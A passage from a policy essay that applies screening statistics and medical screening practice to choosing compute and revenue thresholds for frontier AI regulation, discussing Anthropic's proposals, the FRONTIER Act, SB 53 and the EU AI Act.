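Companies trying to stay below the revenue threshold would be more likely to adjust their accounts or their structure than their sales. Suppose customers pay a cloud provider $600 million for access to a model, and the provider keeps $150 million. Depending on the contract, the developer might book $600 million as revenue or only $450 million, which is below the threshold. A company could also move its research into a separate firm with no customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such tricks, including tests of common control in banking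 law, and that they would be obvious among so few developers. California's affiliates clause deals with the simplest of these tricks.

The small number of developers makes bunching harder to measure. Garicano and his colleagues could see it because they had data on the whole population of French firms. Only a handful of AI companies are near $500 million, so one or two just below the line could easily be there by chance. A regulator would have to go through their contracts and accounts to tell.

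## Where to put the cut-off

Whichever indicator a law uses, legislators have to choose a cut-off. A lower compute cut-off catches more hazardous models but also flags more harmless ones, while a higher cut-off flags fewer harmless models but misses more hazardous ones. No compute cut-off avoids both errors, because some hazardous models take less compute to train than some harmless ones.

The strict cut-off in the example cohort flags 16 of the 20 hazardous models and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. If a looser cut-off flags 19 hazardous models and 147 harmless ones, sensitivity rises from 80% to 95%, specificity falls from 95% to 85%, and the positive predictive value falls from 25% to 11%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a hazardous model than to flag a harmless one.

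### The curve of possible cut-offs

Statisticians draw this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of harmless models that a cut-off flags. The vertical axis is sensitivity. Each cut-off is one point on the curve. A cut-off too high for any model to reach is at the bottom left (0%, 0%), and one that flags every model is at the top right (100%, 100%). The strict cut-off is at (5%, 80%) and the looser one at (15%, 95%). A test no better than chance gives a straight line between the two corners, and a good test gives a curve that bows towards the top left.

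The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is a choice between two points on the same ROC curve. The higher cut-off flags fewer harmless models but may miss more dangerous ones. Improving that trade-off requires a better test, and the current one gets worse as training becomes more efficient.

The slope of the curve is the gain in sensitivity for each percentage point added to the false positive rate. Between the strict cut-off and the looser one, sensitivity rises by 15 percentage points and the false positive rate by 10, so the slope is 1.5. The slope is also a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a test result is in the two groups. Of the hazardous models, 15% (3 of 20) lie between the two cut-offs, against 10% of the harmless ones (98 of 980), so a hazardous model is 1.5 times as likely to be there.

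### The rule for choosing

Let p be the prevalence of hazardous models, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per model is:

p × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × F

Now lower the cut-off slightly, so that it takes in a narrow band of models with a little less compute. If the band contains a share h of all hazardous models and a share n of all harmless ones, the change avoids misses worth p × h × M and adds false alarms costing (1 − p) × n × F. It is worth making if the first amount is larger, which means:

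h ÷ n > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (F ÷ M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio. A regulator should lower the cut-off until the likelihood ratio at that point falls to the value on the right.

The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) derives the same rule with calculus and gives a medical example. Finding the disease early adds half a year of life and a false alarm takes away a twentieth of a year, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the required ratio is 0.9, and the best cut-off on the council's curve has a sensitivity of 80% and flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the required ratio is 9.9, and the best cut-off has a sensitivity of 42% and flags 1% of healthy people. The test should therefore be stricter when the disease is rarer, even though each miss is just as bad.

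At the example cohort's prevalence of 2%, (1 − p) ÷ p is 49. The required likelihood ratio is 4.9 if a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.49 if it is a hundred times as harmful. A ratio below 1 means the model's compute makes it less likely to be hazardous than the average model. Flagging such a model can still be right if a miss is harmful enough.

The looser cut-off catches 3 more hazardous models than the strict one but raises 98 more false alarms. It is therefore better only if a miss is worse than 98 ÷ 3, or about 33, false alarms. The formula gives the same answer, since 49 ÷ 1.5 is also about 33. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the strict cut-off's errors are as bad as 89 false alarms in total, and the looser one's are as bad as 157. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are 449 and 247.

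If a miss is less than about 3 times as bad as a false alarm, having no rule is better than using the strict cut-off. If a miss is more than 833 times as bad, flagging all 1,000 models is better than using the looser cut-off.

These ratios can be turned into cut-offs using the bell curve given earlier for the compute of hazardous models and a second curve for harmless models. A second curve centred on 10^24.7 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, reproduces both cut-offs in the cohort and puts the looser one at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

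| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required likelihood ratio | Best cut-off | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 15 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 19 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 8.8 × 10^24 | 20 | 365 |

The curves are invented, so nobody should write these cut-offs into a statute. But they show that two people who agree completely about the models can still want very different thresholds, one below both the American and European thresholds and the other above both, because they weigh the errors differently.

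### What a flag leads to

Neither cost is a fixed property of a model, because both depend on what the law requires after a flag. A false alarm wastes the cost of the duty. A miss forfeits the harm that the duty would have prevented, less the money saved by not imposing it. Suppose that a hazardous model would do $1 billion of harm on average if nobody intervened, and that three possible duties have these invented costs and benefits:

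| Duty | Cost per model | Harm prevented if the model is hazardous | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best option in the example cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | $0.5 million | $5 million | 9 | Strict cut-off |
| Outside audit | $4 million | $200 million | 49 | Looser cut-off |
| Halt for several months | $500 million | $900 million | 0.8 | No flags on compute alone |

Although the audit costs eight times as much as the report, it should have the looser cut-off and apply more widely, because it prevents forty times as much harm.

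A duty becomes worthwhile when the probability that a model is hazardous reaches the duty's cost divided by the harm it prevents. This break-even probability is 10% for the report, 2% for the audit and 56% for the halt. A model above the strict cut-off has only a 25% chance of being hazardous, so a regulator would need evidence about the model itself before halting it.

Medicine sets its standards in the same way. An appendix to FDA's *DxGoals* (2025), a software tool for setting accuracy goals for medical tests, works through examples for two cancers. A positive blood test for ovarian cancer can lead to surgery, and researchers have proposed accepting ten operations for each cancer found. About 0.16% of women aged 40 to 64 develop the disease each year, so a positive result needs a likelihood ratio of about 70 to meet that standard. A positive test for the virus that causes cervical cancer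 leads to a colposcopy, a close look at the cervix, which doctors offer once the five-year risk reaches about 1%. If the risk is 0.5% before the test, a likelihood ratio of 2 is enough.

The best-known rules for deciding whether to screen at all come from *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968), which J. M. G. Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, wrote for the World Health Organization. Several of its ten criteria concern the disease and the test. The disease should be important and have a detectable early stage, doctors should understand how it develops, and people should find the test acceptable. Other criteria call for an accepted treatment, facilities to diagnose and treat people, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should also be reasonable, and screening should continue over time.

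The most important criteria here concern what happens after a positive result, because screening is worthwhile only if something useful follows. The formula leads to the same conclusion. If the duty prevents no harm, a miss does no extra harm and every flag is a waste, so the best cut-off flags nobody.

Frontier AI meets these criteria only in part. Treatments of a sort exist, since developers can strengthen safeguards, protect a model's weights or delay its release. Facilities are scarcer, and Anthropic (2026) concedes in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments, that there is no mature system of independent evaluation yet. It also offers "a range of options" for blocking dangerous models instead of one policy on which models to treat.

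When evaluators can examine only a limited number of models, a looser cut-off can be worse than a strict one. Suppose they can examine 65 models a year. With the strict cut-off, they examine every flagged model and find 16 hazardous ones. The looser cut-off flags 166 models, and if they choose 65 of those at random, they find only about 7 hazardous ones. They could avoid this by starting with the largest models, but then the looser cut-off has no advantage until they hire more people. It would look much better if they had a quick second test to clear most of the harmless models first.

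The FRONTIER Act bases duties mainly on the developer's size. Under the U.S. House text, every frontier developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only the larger ones need a risk framework and an annual audit. This is a sensible way to limit the burden of false alarms, because richer companies have the heavier duties. Under the formula, duties would also increase with the evidence that a model is hazardous, and the bill partly does this for very large developers. Their licensed assessor must report at least every six months and sets the exact frequency based on how severe the catastrophic risks are and how they are changing. Its reports must include any corrective action it recommends.

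### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

In October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked. The draft kept the 10^25 threshold and a $500 million revenue test, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's published ideas into legislative language (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

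David Sacks, formerly President Trump's leading adviser on AI, objected within a day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He thinks small firms would struggle to absorb the costs and large ones would gain an advantage over them.

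The main argument for a cut-off of 10^25 is that a higher one would miss more hazardous models. When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic called 10^26 an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. It has since reported that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. A cut-off of 10^25 also gets easier to justify as training gets cheaper. With the invented curves, 10^25 is the best cut-off only if one miss is as bad as about 770 false alarms. If efficiency triples in a year and developers of hazardous models use the whole gain to shrink their training runs, that figure drops to about 145.

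The size conditions strengthen this case. In the example cohort, companies above the revenue line made 12 of the hazardous models and 20 of the harmless ones above the strict cut-off. Suppose they also made 2 of the 3 hazardous models and 26 of the 98 harmless ones between the two cut-offs. If the rule covers only those companies, loosening the cut-off adds 13 false alarms for each extra hazardous model caught, instead of 33. Each false alarm should also create less work, because a company that already has a risk framework and an outside evaluator can add another model more easily.

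Sacks's best point is the word "eventually", because the compute condition will exclude fewer and fewer companies with $500 million in AI revenue. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which any of them can afford. Coverage will then depend increasingly on the size test, which a successful software company with no dangerous model might meet. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's large open-weight model might also have to count the original training run as its own. Sacks has argued elsewhere that smaller, focused models force the big companies to lower their prices. If he is right, customers would bear part of the cost of each false alarm.

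The text of the June framework supports Anthropic's position on who is covered today. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget is exempt, whatever it trains. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as large enough to be covered.

Although the FRONTIER Act has a higher compute line than Anthropic's framework, its size conditions can reach smaller companies than the framework's do. Suppose a developer earns $100 million and spends $400 million on AI each year. Over 36 months, that comes to $300 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending, so the act would treat it as a large developer if it trained a model above 10^26. Anthropic's framework would exempt it. Anyone worried mainly about start-ups therefore has reason to examine the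 size conditions at least as closely as the compute line.

The factor of 100 is a weaker objection than it sounds. The largest run on Epoch AI's public list took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the proposed line, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than ten times the line. More importantly, distance from the frontier matters only if "hazardous" is defined relative to the frontier. Sacks uses a relative standard, since he wants the rules to apply to true frontier companies, but Anthropic says it based its thresholds on what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, regardless of where the frontier is.

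The two sides also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and said, "I think this is becoming a panic." In the formula, that means a lower prevalence, less harm from a miss, or both. If only 2 models in 1,000 were hazardous instead of 20, the looser cut-off would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 333 times as bad as a false alarm. Believing that each miss does a tenth of the harm has almost the same effect. We therefore can't infer from someone's preferred threshold which of the two they believe.

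They also differ on what should happen to a flagged developer. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, companies pay for harm after it happens, and regulators don't need to decide beforehand which models are hazardous. This works well for ordinary damage but is less convincing for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company can't pay in full and so has less reason to prevent it.

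The leaked draft would impose fewer burdens than the word "approval" suggests. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The grounds for doing so would be an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Rijo reports that a halt would last 45 days.

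These provisions make false alarms less burdensome, but they also make flags less useful. In a post on X that Hashim quotes, Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, said that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such an audit might prevent very little harm, which weakens the case for a low cut-off. The court would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The requirement of imminent catastrophe partly answers his objection, but once that requirement is met, the court would weigh F and not M.

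On balance, the start-up objection is weak against the proposal as written but stronger as a prediction about the next few years. If the size test eventually catches too many harmless companies, legislators can raise it and keep the lower compute threshold.

### When a miss could be a catastrophe

Some people reject this way of choosing a cut-off because the cost of a catastrophe outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose a hazardous model has a 1% chance of killing ten million people, and a government values each life at $10 million. The expected harm is then $1 trillion. If a $4 million audit would prevent all of it, a miss costs as much as 250,000 false alarms. With the invented curves, the best cut-off falls to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and flags 83% of the harmless models in the cohort. A slightly worse catastrophe would lower the cut-off further, into a range where it depends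 on the far tail of a curve that nobody has measured.

The calculation should count only the harm that an audit can prevent. If an audit prevented a thousandth of the expected harm, it would save $1 billion, and the best cut-off would return to about 1.8 × 10^25. But nobody knows how much harm an audit prevents, so the best cut-off is still uncertain.

False alarms can also be disastrous. Halting a harmless model might delay a medicine or leave software flaws unrepaired. The U.S. House of Representatives bill takes such losses into account by defining acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The harm from false alarms is a serious argument against careless halts, but a much weaker one against reports and audits, which needn't delay anything.

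If evaluators can examine only 65 models, examining a harmless one means leaving another unexamined, so a false alarm can lead to a catastrophe they might have prevented. The expected harm from a false alarm and from a miss then both scale with the size of the catastrophe, so its size cancels out when the two are compared. The best policy is to examine the models with the highest likelihood ratios first, whether a miss would cost a billion dollars or a trillion. The size of the catastrophe still matters a great deal for how many evaluators a government should pay for.

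Legislators can also start from a proposed cut-off and work out what value it places on catching a hazardous model. With the invented curves, a cut-off of 10^26 is best if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. At $4 million per audit, that puts the cost of a miss at about $54 million, roughly a twentieth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic under California's law. A cut-off of 10^25 implies a cost of about $3 billion, or about $580 million after a year in which efficiency triples. A legislator who finds $54 million absurdly low has a reason to want a lower cut-off, though doubting that an audit could prevent $580 million of harm would be a reason to resist going as low as 10^25.

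## How two-stage screening works in medicine

A quick second test greatly reduces the burden of false alarms from a loose first cut-off. If evaluators can clear a harmless model with one examination, a false alarm leads only to that examination instead of years of unnecessary obligations. Doctors usually work this way. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 22 diagnostic pathways, 16 of which used more than one test.

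### Two tests in a row

In serial testing, only people who test positive on the first test get the second, and only those who test positive on both count as positive. If the two tests make their mistakes independently:

combined sensitivity = first sensitivity × second sensitivity

combined false positive rate = first false positive rate × second false positive rate

Two-stage screening counts a person as positive only if both tests are positive. This keeps the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity) low, but the combination can never be more sensitive than the less sensitive of the two tests.

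In parallel testing, a positive result on either test is enough. The misses now multiply, and so do the specificities:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − first sensitivity) × (1 − second sensitivity)

combined specificity = first specificity × second specificity

Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated both designs for Covid-19. They assumed a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% for a rapid test, and 90% and 98% for a laboratory PCR test. Requiring both tests to be positive gives a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 99.94%. Accepting a positive result on either test gives a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of about 95%.

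One of their scenarios resembles screening at a border, with 50 infected people among 100,000. The rapid test alone finds 35 of them and raises about 3,000 false alarms. Confirming each positive by PCR cuts the false alarms to about 60, misses three or four more infected people, and takes 3,034 PCR tests instead of the 100,000 needed to test everyone. The order of the tests doesn't affect accuracy, so the cheaper one goes first.

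Suppose evaluators give the flagged models in the example cohort a second test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The fractions in the table are averages.

| First cut-off | Second tests | Hazardous models found | Harmless models still flagged | Overall sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 65 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 72% | 75% |
| Looser | 166 | 17.1 | 14.7 | 85.5% | 54% |

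The strict cut-off excludes four hazardous models before the second test, so even if that test were perfect, the strict design would catch only 80% of hazardous models. The looser design catches more with an imperfect second test. The first stage should therefore be loose. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, also recommends starting with a highly sensitive test and following it with a highly specific one, which can be expensive because few people need it.

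The looser cut-off requires 101 more second tests and finds 2.7 more hazardous models, or about 37 extra tests for each one. But it adds fewer than 4 final false alarms for each extra hazardous model found, compared with 33 when there is no second test. If a second test is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, the looser cut-off is better once a miss is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Without a second test, a miss would have to be 33 times as bad.

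A regulator could raise sensitivity further by giving the second test to the 935 models below the strict cut-off and flagging any model that tests positive on either test. That would find 98% of the hazardous models, but the regulator would have to examine nearly the whole cohort, and only 12% of the flags would be correct.

### When the tests share their mistakes

The multiplication works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers often assume this because it keeps the mathematics simple and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests' errors are related.

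The correction is an extra term called the covariance, which is positive when two tests tend to agree about people who have the same true condition. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the formulas for serial testing, which amount to:

combined sensitivity = (first sensitivity × second sensitivity) + covariance among the ill

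combined false positive rate = (first false positive rate × second false positive rate) + covariance among the healthy

In the example cohort, the second test would wrongly flag 98 of the 980 harmless models if evaluators ran it on all of them. If its errors are independent of the first test's, about 5 of those 98 are among the 49 harmless models that the first test already flagged at the strict cut-off. At worst, the second test also flags all 49 and so clears none of them. The middle row below sets both covariances halfway between these extremes, the value that *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses for moderate dependence.

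| Errors of the two tests | Hazardous models found | Harmless models still flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Moderately alike | 15.2 | 27 | 36% |
| As alike as possible | 16 | 49 | 25% |

With moderate dependence, the second test clears only half as many harmless models, about 22 instead of 44. Sensitivity rises slightly, but only because the first test has already discarded more of the hazardous models that the second test can't detect. This also weakens the case for loosening the first cut-off, because the second test would now detect 70% of the hazardous models below the strict cut-off instead of 90%.

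Fanshawe and colleagues show how much assuming independent errors can overstate the benefit of a second test. They used records of patients in Oxford who had taken the same stool test twice because of symptoms. The first test found 9 of 10 bowel cancers. If its errors were independent, accepting a positive result on either test should have found 99% of cancers. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%.

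Ten cancers are too few to prove much, and the confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%. The 1,299 patients without cancer provide better evidence. If the two tests' results had been independent, their combined specificity would have been 81%. It was 86%, because many of the same healthy people tested positive both times. A second test that looks for something different is usually more useful than a repeat of the first.

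### Stool tests and colonoscopies

The Netherlands invites everyone aged 55 to 75 to take a stool test every two years. The test measures haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red. When the programme began in 2014, the cut-off for a colonoscopy was 15 micrograms per gram of stool. More people tested positive than the hospitals could examine, so halfway through the year the programme raised the cut-off to 47.

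This created a natural experiment. Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, followed both groups into the next round, when the higher cut-off applied to everyone. They counted cancers together with advanced adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancers.

| Cut-off in first round | Positive in first round | Found in first round, per 1,000 people | Found in second round | Total |
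|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.1% | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| 47 | 6.3% | 31.5 | 14.1 | 45.6 |

The stricter cut-off found about 12 fewer cases per 1,000 people in the first round, and the second round made up for only about 5 of them. The groups were not randomized, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age. Most of the missed cases were polyps. For cancers alone, the totals were 7.5 and 6.9 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

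Serial testing also depends on people turning up for the second test. In the Dutch second round, 82.5% of those who tested positive had a colonoscopy. In the Czech Republic, only 58% had one within six months, according to *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* (Suchanek, Ambrozova and colleagues, 2026). Of all the Czech colonoscopies that followed a positive stool test, 42% found an adenoma and 3.3% found cancer.

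Attendance, the share of flagged cases that receive the second test, is in effect a third number to multiply by when calculating overall sensitivity. If only 58% of the flagged models in the example cohort received their second test, the looser design's sensitivity would fall from 85.5% to about 50%, below that of the strict design with full attendance.

### Interval cancers

Screening programmes can't give a colonoscopy to everyone with a negative stool test, so they find out what the test missed by waiting to see who is later diagnosed with cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next test is due. Some of these cancers may have started after the test, but *Interval cancers in a national colorectal screening programme* considers that very rare within two years and treats most interval cancers as missed by the test.

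The Dutch researchers linked their screening records to the national cancer registry, which covers people who tested negative as well as people who tested positive. This largely avoids the verification bias that arises when only positive results get a follow-up. Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, studied 2.3 million people in their first round at the higher cut-off. Screening found 12,183 cancers, and 2,256 interval cancers appeared later, about 10 for every 10,000 negative tests. The simplest estimate of sensitivity is:

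12,183 ÷ (12,183 + 2,256) = 84.4%

A different method divides the number of interval cancers by the number of cancers expected in the same period without screening. The result was 24%, which implies a sensitivity of about 76%.

The two methods also disagreed about the second round. Sensitivity fell to 73.5% by the simple method but rose to 79.1% by the other. The first round had already removed many of the cancers that had built up over the years, so screening had fewer left to find. Interval cancers therefore made up a larger share of the total, even though they had become slightly rarer. A programme that relied on the simple method might have concluded that its test was getting worse.

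Both methods also fail to count some missed slow-growing cancers. If a tumour causes no symptoms before the next round and the next test finds it, it counts as a success for that round but not as a miss for the previous one.

The share was much lower in a regional study in Scotland, where the cut-off is 80. Of 546 cancers diagnosed within two years of screening, 289 (53%) were in people who had tested positive, according to *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers*. The higher cut-off probably explains part of the gap with the Netherlands, though the two populations may differ in other ways.

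Lowering the Dutch cut-off would help less than these figures suggest. Within two years, 1.08% of people just below it developed an interval cancer, compared with 0.06% of people with no measurable blood. But so many people had no measurable blood that half of the interval cancers occurred in this group, and no cut-off could have caught those. By Breekveldt and colleagues' counts, a cut-off of 20 would have flagged 56,319 more people, of whom 497 later developed an interval cancer. That is about 113 colonoscopies for each interval cancer, compared with 12 positive tests for each cancer that the programme found. The extra colonoscopies would also have found polyps.

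Breekveldt and colleagues suggest using the blood measurement to tailor screening to each person's risk. For example, someone just below the cut-off might be screened again sooner than someone with no measurable blood. This would use information that is lost when results are reported only as positive or negative.

### HPV tests and when to test again

Nearly all cervical cancers come from the human papillomavirus (HPV), so a test for the virus misses very few of them. But it gives many false alarms, because most infections are harmless. About 70% of new infections disappear within a year, according to *Triaging women with human papillomavirus infection and normal cytology or low‐grade dyskaryosis*. Programmes therefore need a second test to choose which infected women should have a colposcopy.

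*Primary cervical screening with high risk human papillomavirus testing* (Rebolj, Rimmer and colleagues, 2019) reported on a large English pilot in which 12.7% of the 183,970 women who had the HPV test were positive. For these women, laboratory staff then examined cells from the same sample under a microscope, a test called cytology. If the cells were abnormal, the woman went straight to colposcopy, as 4.2% of all those screened did. If the cells looked normal, she was tested again after 12 months and, if still infected, usually once more after 24 months. If the infection had lasted that long, she was referred whatever the cells looked like.

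The programme tested women again later if their second test was negative, instead of discharging them. Immediate referral found 3,060 women with moderate or severe precancerous changes or cancer. The total eventually reached 4,156, mostly because of the later tests. If the programme had treated normal cytology as final, about a quarter of these women would have had to wait for the next routine round or for symptoms.

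The HPV design required roughly 80% more colposcopies than using cytology as the first test, and found about 50% more of these cases. But a sensitive first test doesn't always lead to more referrals. In China's national programme, HPV testing with a second test sent 3.5% of women to colposcopy, compared with 4.0% for cytology alone, and still found more cases (5.5 per 1,000 women compared with 4.4), according to *Real-world effectiveness of primary screening with high-risk human papillomavirus testing*.

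Cytology is the weakest step in this sequence. *Cervical cancer screening using DNA methylation triage in a real-world population* reports that, among 2,377 women with a positive HPV test who were followed for six years, cytology identified only 61% of those who had precancerous changes or cancer. A chemical test on DNA, combined with a check for the two most dangerous types of the virus, would have identified 78% with fewer referrals. The English tests also weren't independent, because the laboratory staff knew that a woman had HPV when they examined her cells. They may have looked harder for abnormalities, which would increase both cytology's sensitivity and its false alarms.

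The pilot also provided a way to decide how long women can safely wait between rounds. *Extension of cervical screening intervals with primary human papillomavirus testing* (Rebolj, Cuschieri and colleagues, 2022) assumed that the health service already accepted the risk remaining after a negative cytology test. Any group with a lower risk could then wait longer, and one with a similar risk should keep the same interval.

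Among women under 50, interval cancers were less than half as common after a negative HPV test as after negative cytology (1.31 versus 2.90 per 100,000 women per year). Severe precancerous changes found at the next round, three years later, allowed a clearer comparison because they are much more common than cancers.

| Result in the first round | Severe changes or cancer in the next round, per 1,000 women | Recommended interval |
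|---|---|---|
| Negative cytology, under 50 | 4.52 | Three years (the existing standard) |
| Negative HPV test, under 50 | 1.21 | Five years |
| Negative HPV test, 50 to 59 | 0.57, after five years | More than five years |
| Positive HPV test, negative on early retest, under 50 | 5.39 | Three years |

The last row shows why a programme should keep the results of earlier tests. These women were free of the virus when they returned to routine screening, but their risk was more than four times that of women who had tested negative from the start.

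The Netherlands has gone further, screening women every five years from 30 to 60 but letting those who test negative at 40 or 50 wait ten. *Risk of cervical precancer among HPV–negative women in the Netherlands* examines whether the ten-year wait is safe for women who had HPV in the previous round. There was little evidence on this because such programmes were so new.

This method depends on a disease that develops slowly and on a level of risk that people already accept. If cancer typically developed one year after the first detectable change, rather than many years after, even a very sensitive test would have to be repeated often.

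### Newborns and floating cut-offs

Screening for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestion, normally uses one blood sample for both stages. In the United States, laboratories first measure a pancreatic protein called immunoreactive trypsinogen (IRT) in a dried spot of a newborn's blood. If the level is high, they test the same sample for variants of the gene that causes the disease.

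Between 2007 and 2022, California screened 7.4 million newborns for cystic fibrosis and DNA-tested the 1.7% with the highest levels of IRT, a blood marker. Sciortino, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Cystic Fibrosis Screening Efficacy and Seasonal Variation in California*, found that 36 of 970 known cases had IRT levels below the cut-off. The programme missed another 44 with levels above it. The DNA stage therefore missed more cases than the IRT stage, and the two stages together missed about 8%.

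In the US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation guideline *Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, McGarry, Raraigh and colleagues (2025) call 95% sensitivity a reasonable goal. Two independent, equally sensitive stages would each need about 97.5% sensitivity to reach it, because their sensitivities multiply.

A fixed cut-off is a problem here because the readings drift. Heat breaks down the protein while samples are in transit, and each new batch of laboratory chemicals can shift the results. In May 2017, California began using a new kit that gave lower readings, just before summer heat lowered them further. The cut-off stayed at 67 nanograms per millilitre, the number of positives dropped, and two babies whose readings were just below the cut-off were missed. The programme then lowered it to 63.

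A floating cut-off avoids this by flagging a set percentage of recent samples, such as the top 4%. If every reading falls by a tenth, the cut-off falls by a tenth too, and the same babies test positive. McGarry and colleagues recommend it over a fixed cut-off, though they admit the studies are few and limited. In Colorado, a floating cut-off would have caught seven of eight babies a fixed one missed. *Missed Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening Cases due to Immunoreactive Trypsinogen Levels* (Kharrazi, Sacramento and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 13 states and found that those with fixed cut-offs missed 3.5% of cases at the first stage, while those with floating cut-offs missed 2.4%.

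California's researchers reached the opposite conclusion for their state. They recalculated 15 years of results as if each laboratory had used a floating cut-off.

| Cut-off | Cases missed at the first stage | Change in DNA tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, as California used it | 36 | – |
| Top 1.6% of each day's samples | 58 | +7% |
| Top 1.6% of each week's samples | 43 | −3% |
| Top 3% of each week's samples | 25 | +82% |
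| Top 4% of each day's samples | 21 | +151% |

With about the same number of DNA tests, the floating cut-off missed more babies than the fixed one. The mix of newborns changes from day to day, so if a laboratory receives many high readings at once, the top 1.6% starts at a higher level and an ill baby can fall below it. Weekly batches did better because they are larger and vary less. The floating cut-offs beat the fixed one only when they flagged more babies, and the study did not test a fixed cut-off that flagged equally many. Much of the advantage that other states see may therefore come from a looser cut-off rather than a floating one.

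A floating cut-off works well when the measurement drifts but the share of babies who are ill stays the same. But if twice as many babies were ill one year, a rule that flags the top 4% would still flag only 4%. Some states also keep a fixed cut-off as a backup so that the floating one can't rise too far.

Neither kind of cut-off can catch many of the affected babies with the lowest IRT levels. In the survey of 13 states, half of the missed babies had IRT levels at or below roughly the 80th percentile of all newborns. To catch them, a state would have to run DNA tests on at least a fifth of its babies.

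The errors of the two stages are also related. The blood marker missed 2% of affected babies with two known disease-causing variants, but 5% of those with other combinations. A DNA panel is also more likely to miss babies in the second group. Loosening the first cut-off would therefore find fewer additional affected babies than the multiplication rule predicts, unless the DNA test also improved.

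To avoid missing babies with rare variants, some programmes refer a baby to a specialist if the IRT level is extremely high, usually above the 99th percentile, even when the DNA panel finds nothing. In Victoria, Australia, this exception accounted for 18 of the 227 diagnoses between 1991 and 2003, when the DNA test looked for only one variant. It produces many referrals for each diagnosis, and McGarry and colleagues consider it unnecessary once the DNA panel can detect at least 95% of the variants in every ancestral group.

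## AI rules read as two-stage screening

The EU's AI Act has most of the parts of a two-stage screening programme. Training compute is the quick first test. A developer can then argue that its model is a false positive, and the European Commission can designate models that the compute test missed. California's SB 53 also starts with a compute test, but no official has to examine the models that the test flags.

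### The European procedure

Article 51 of the act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category on either of two grounds. The model may have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:
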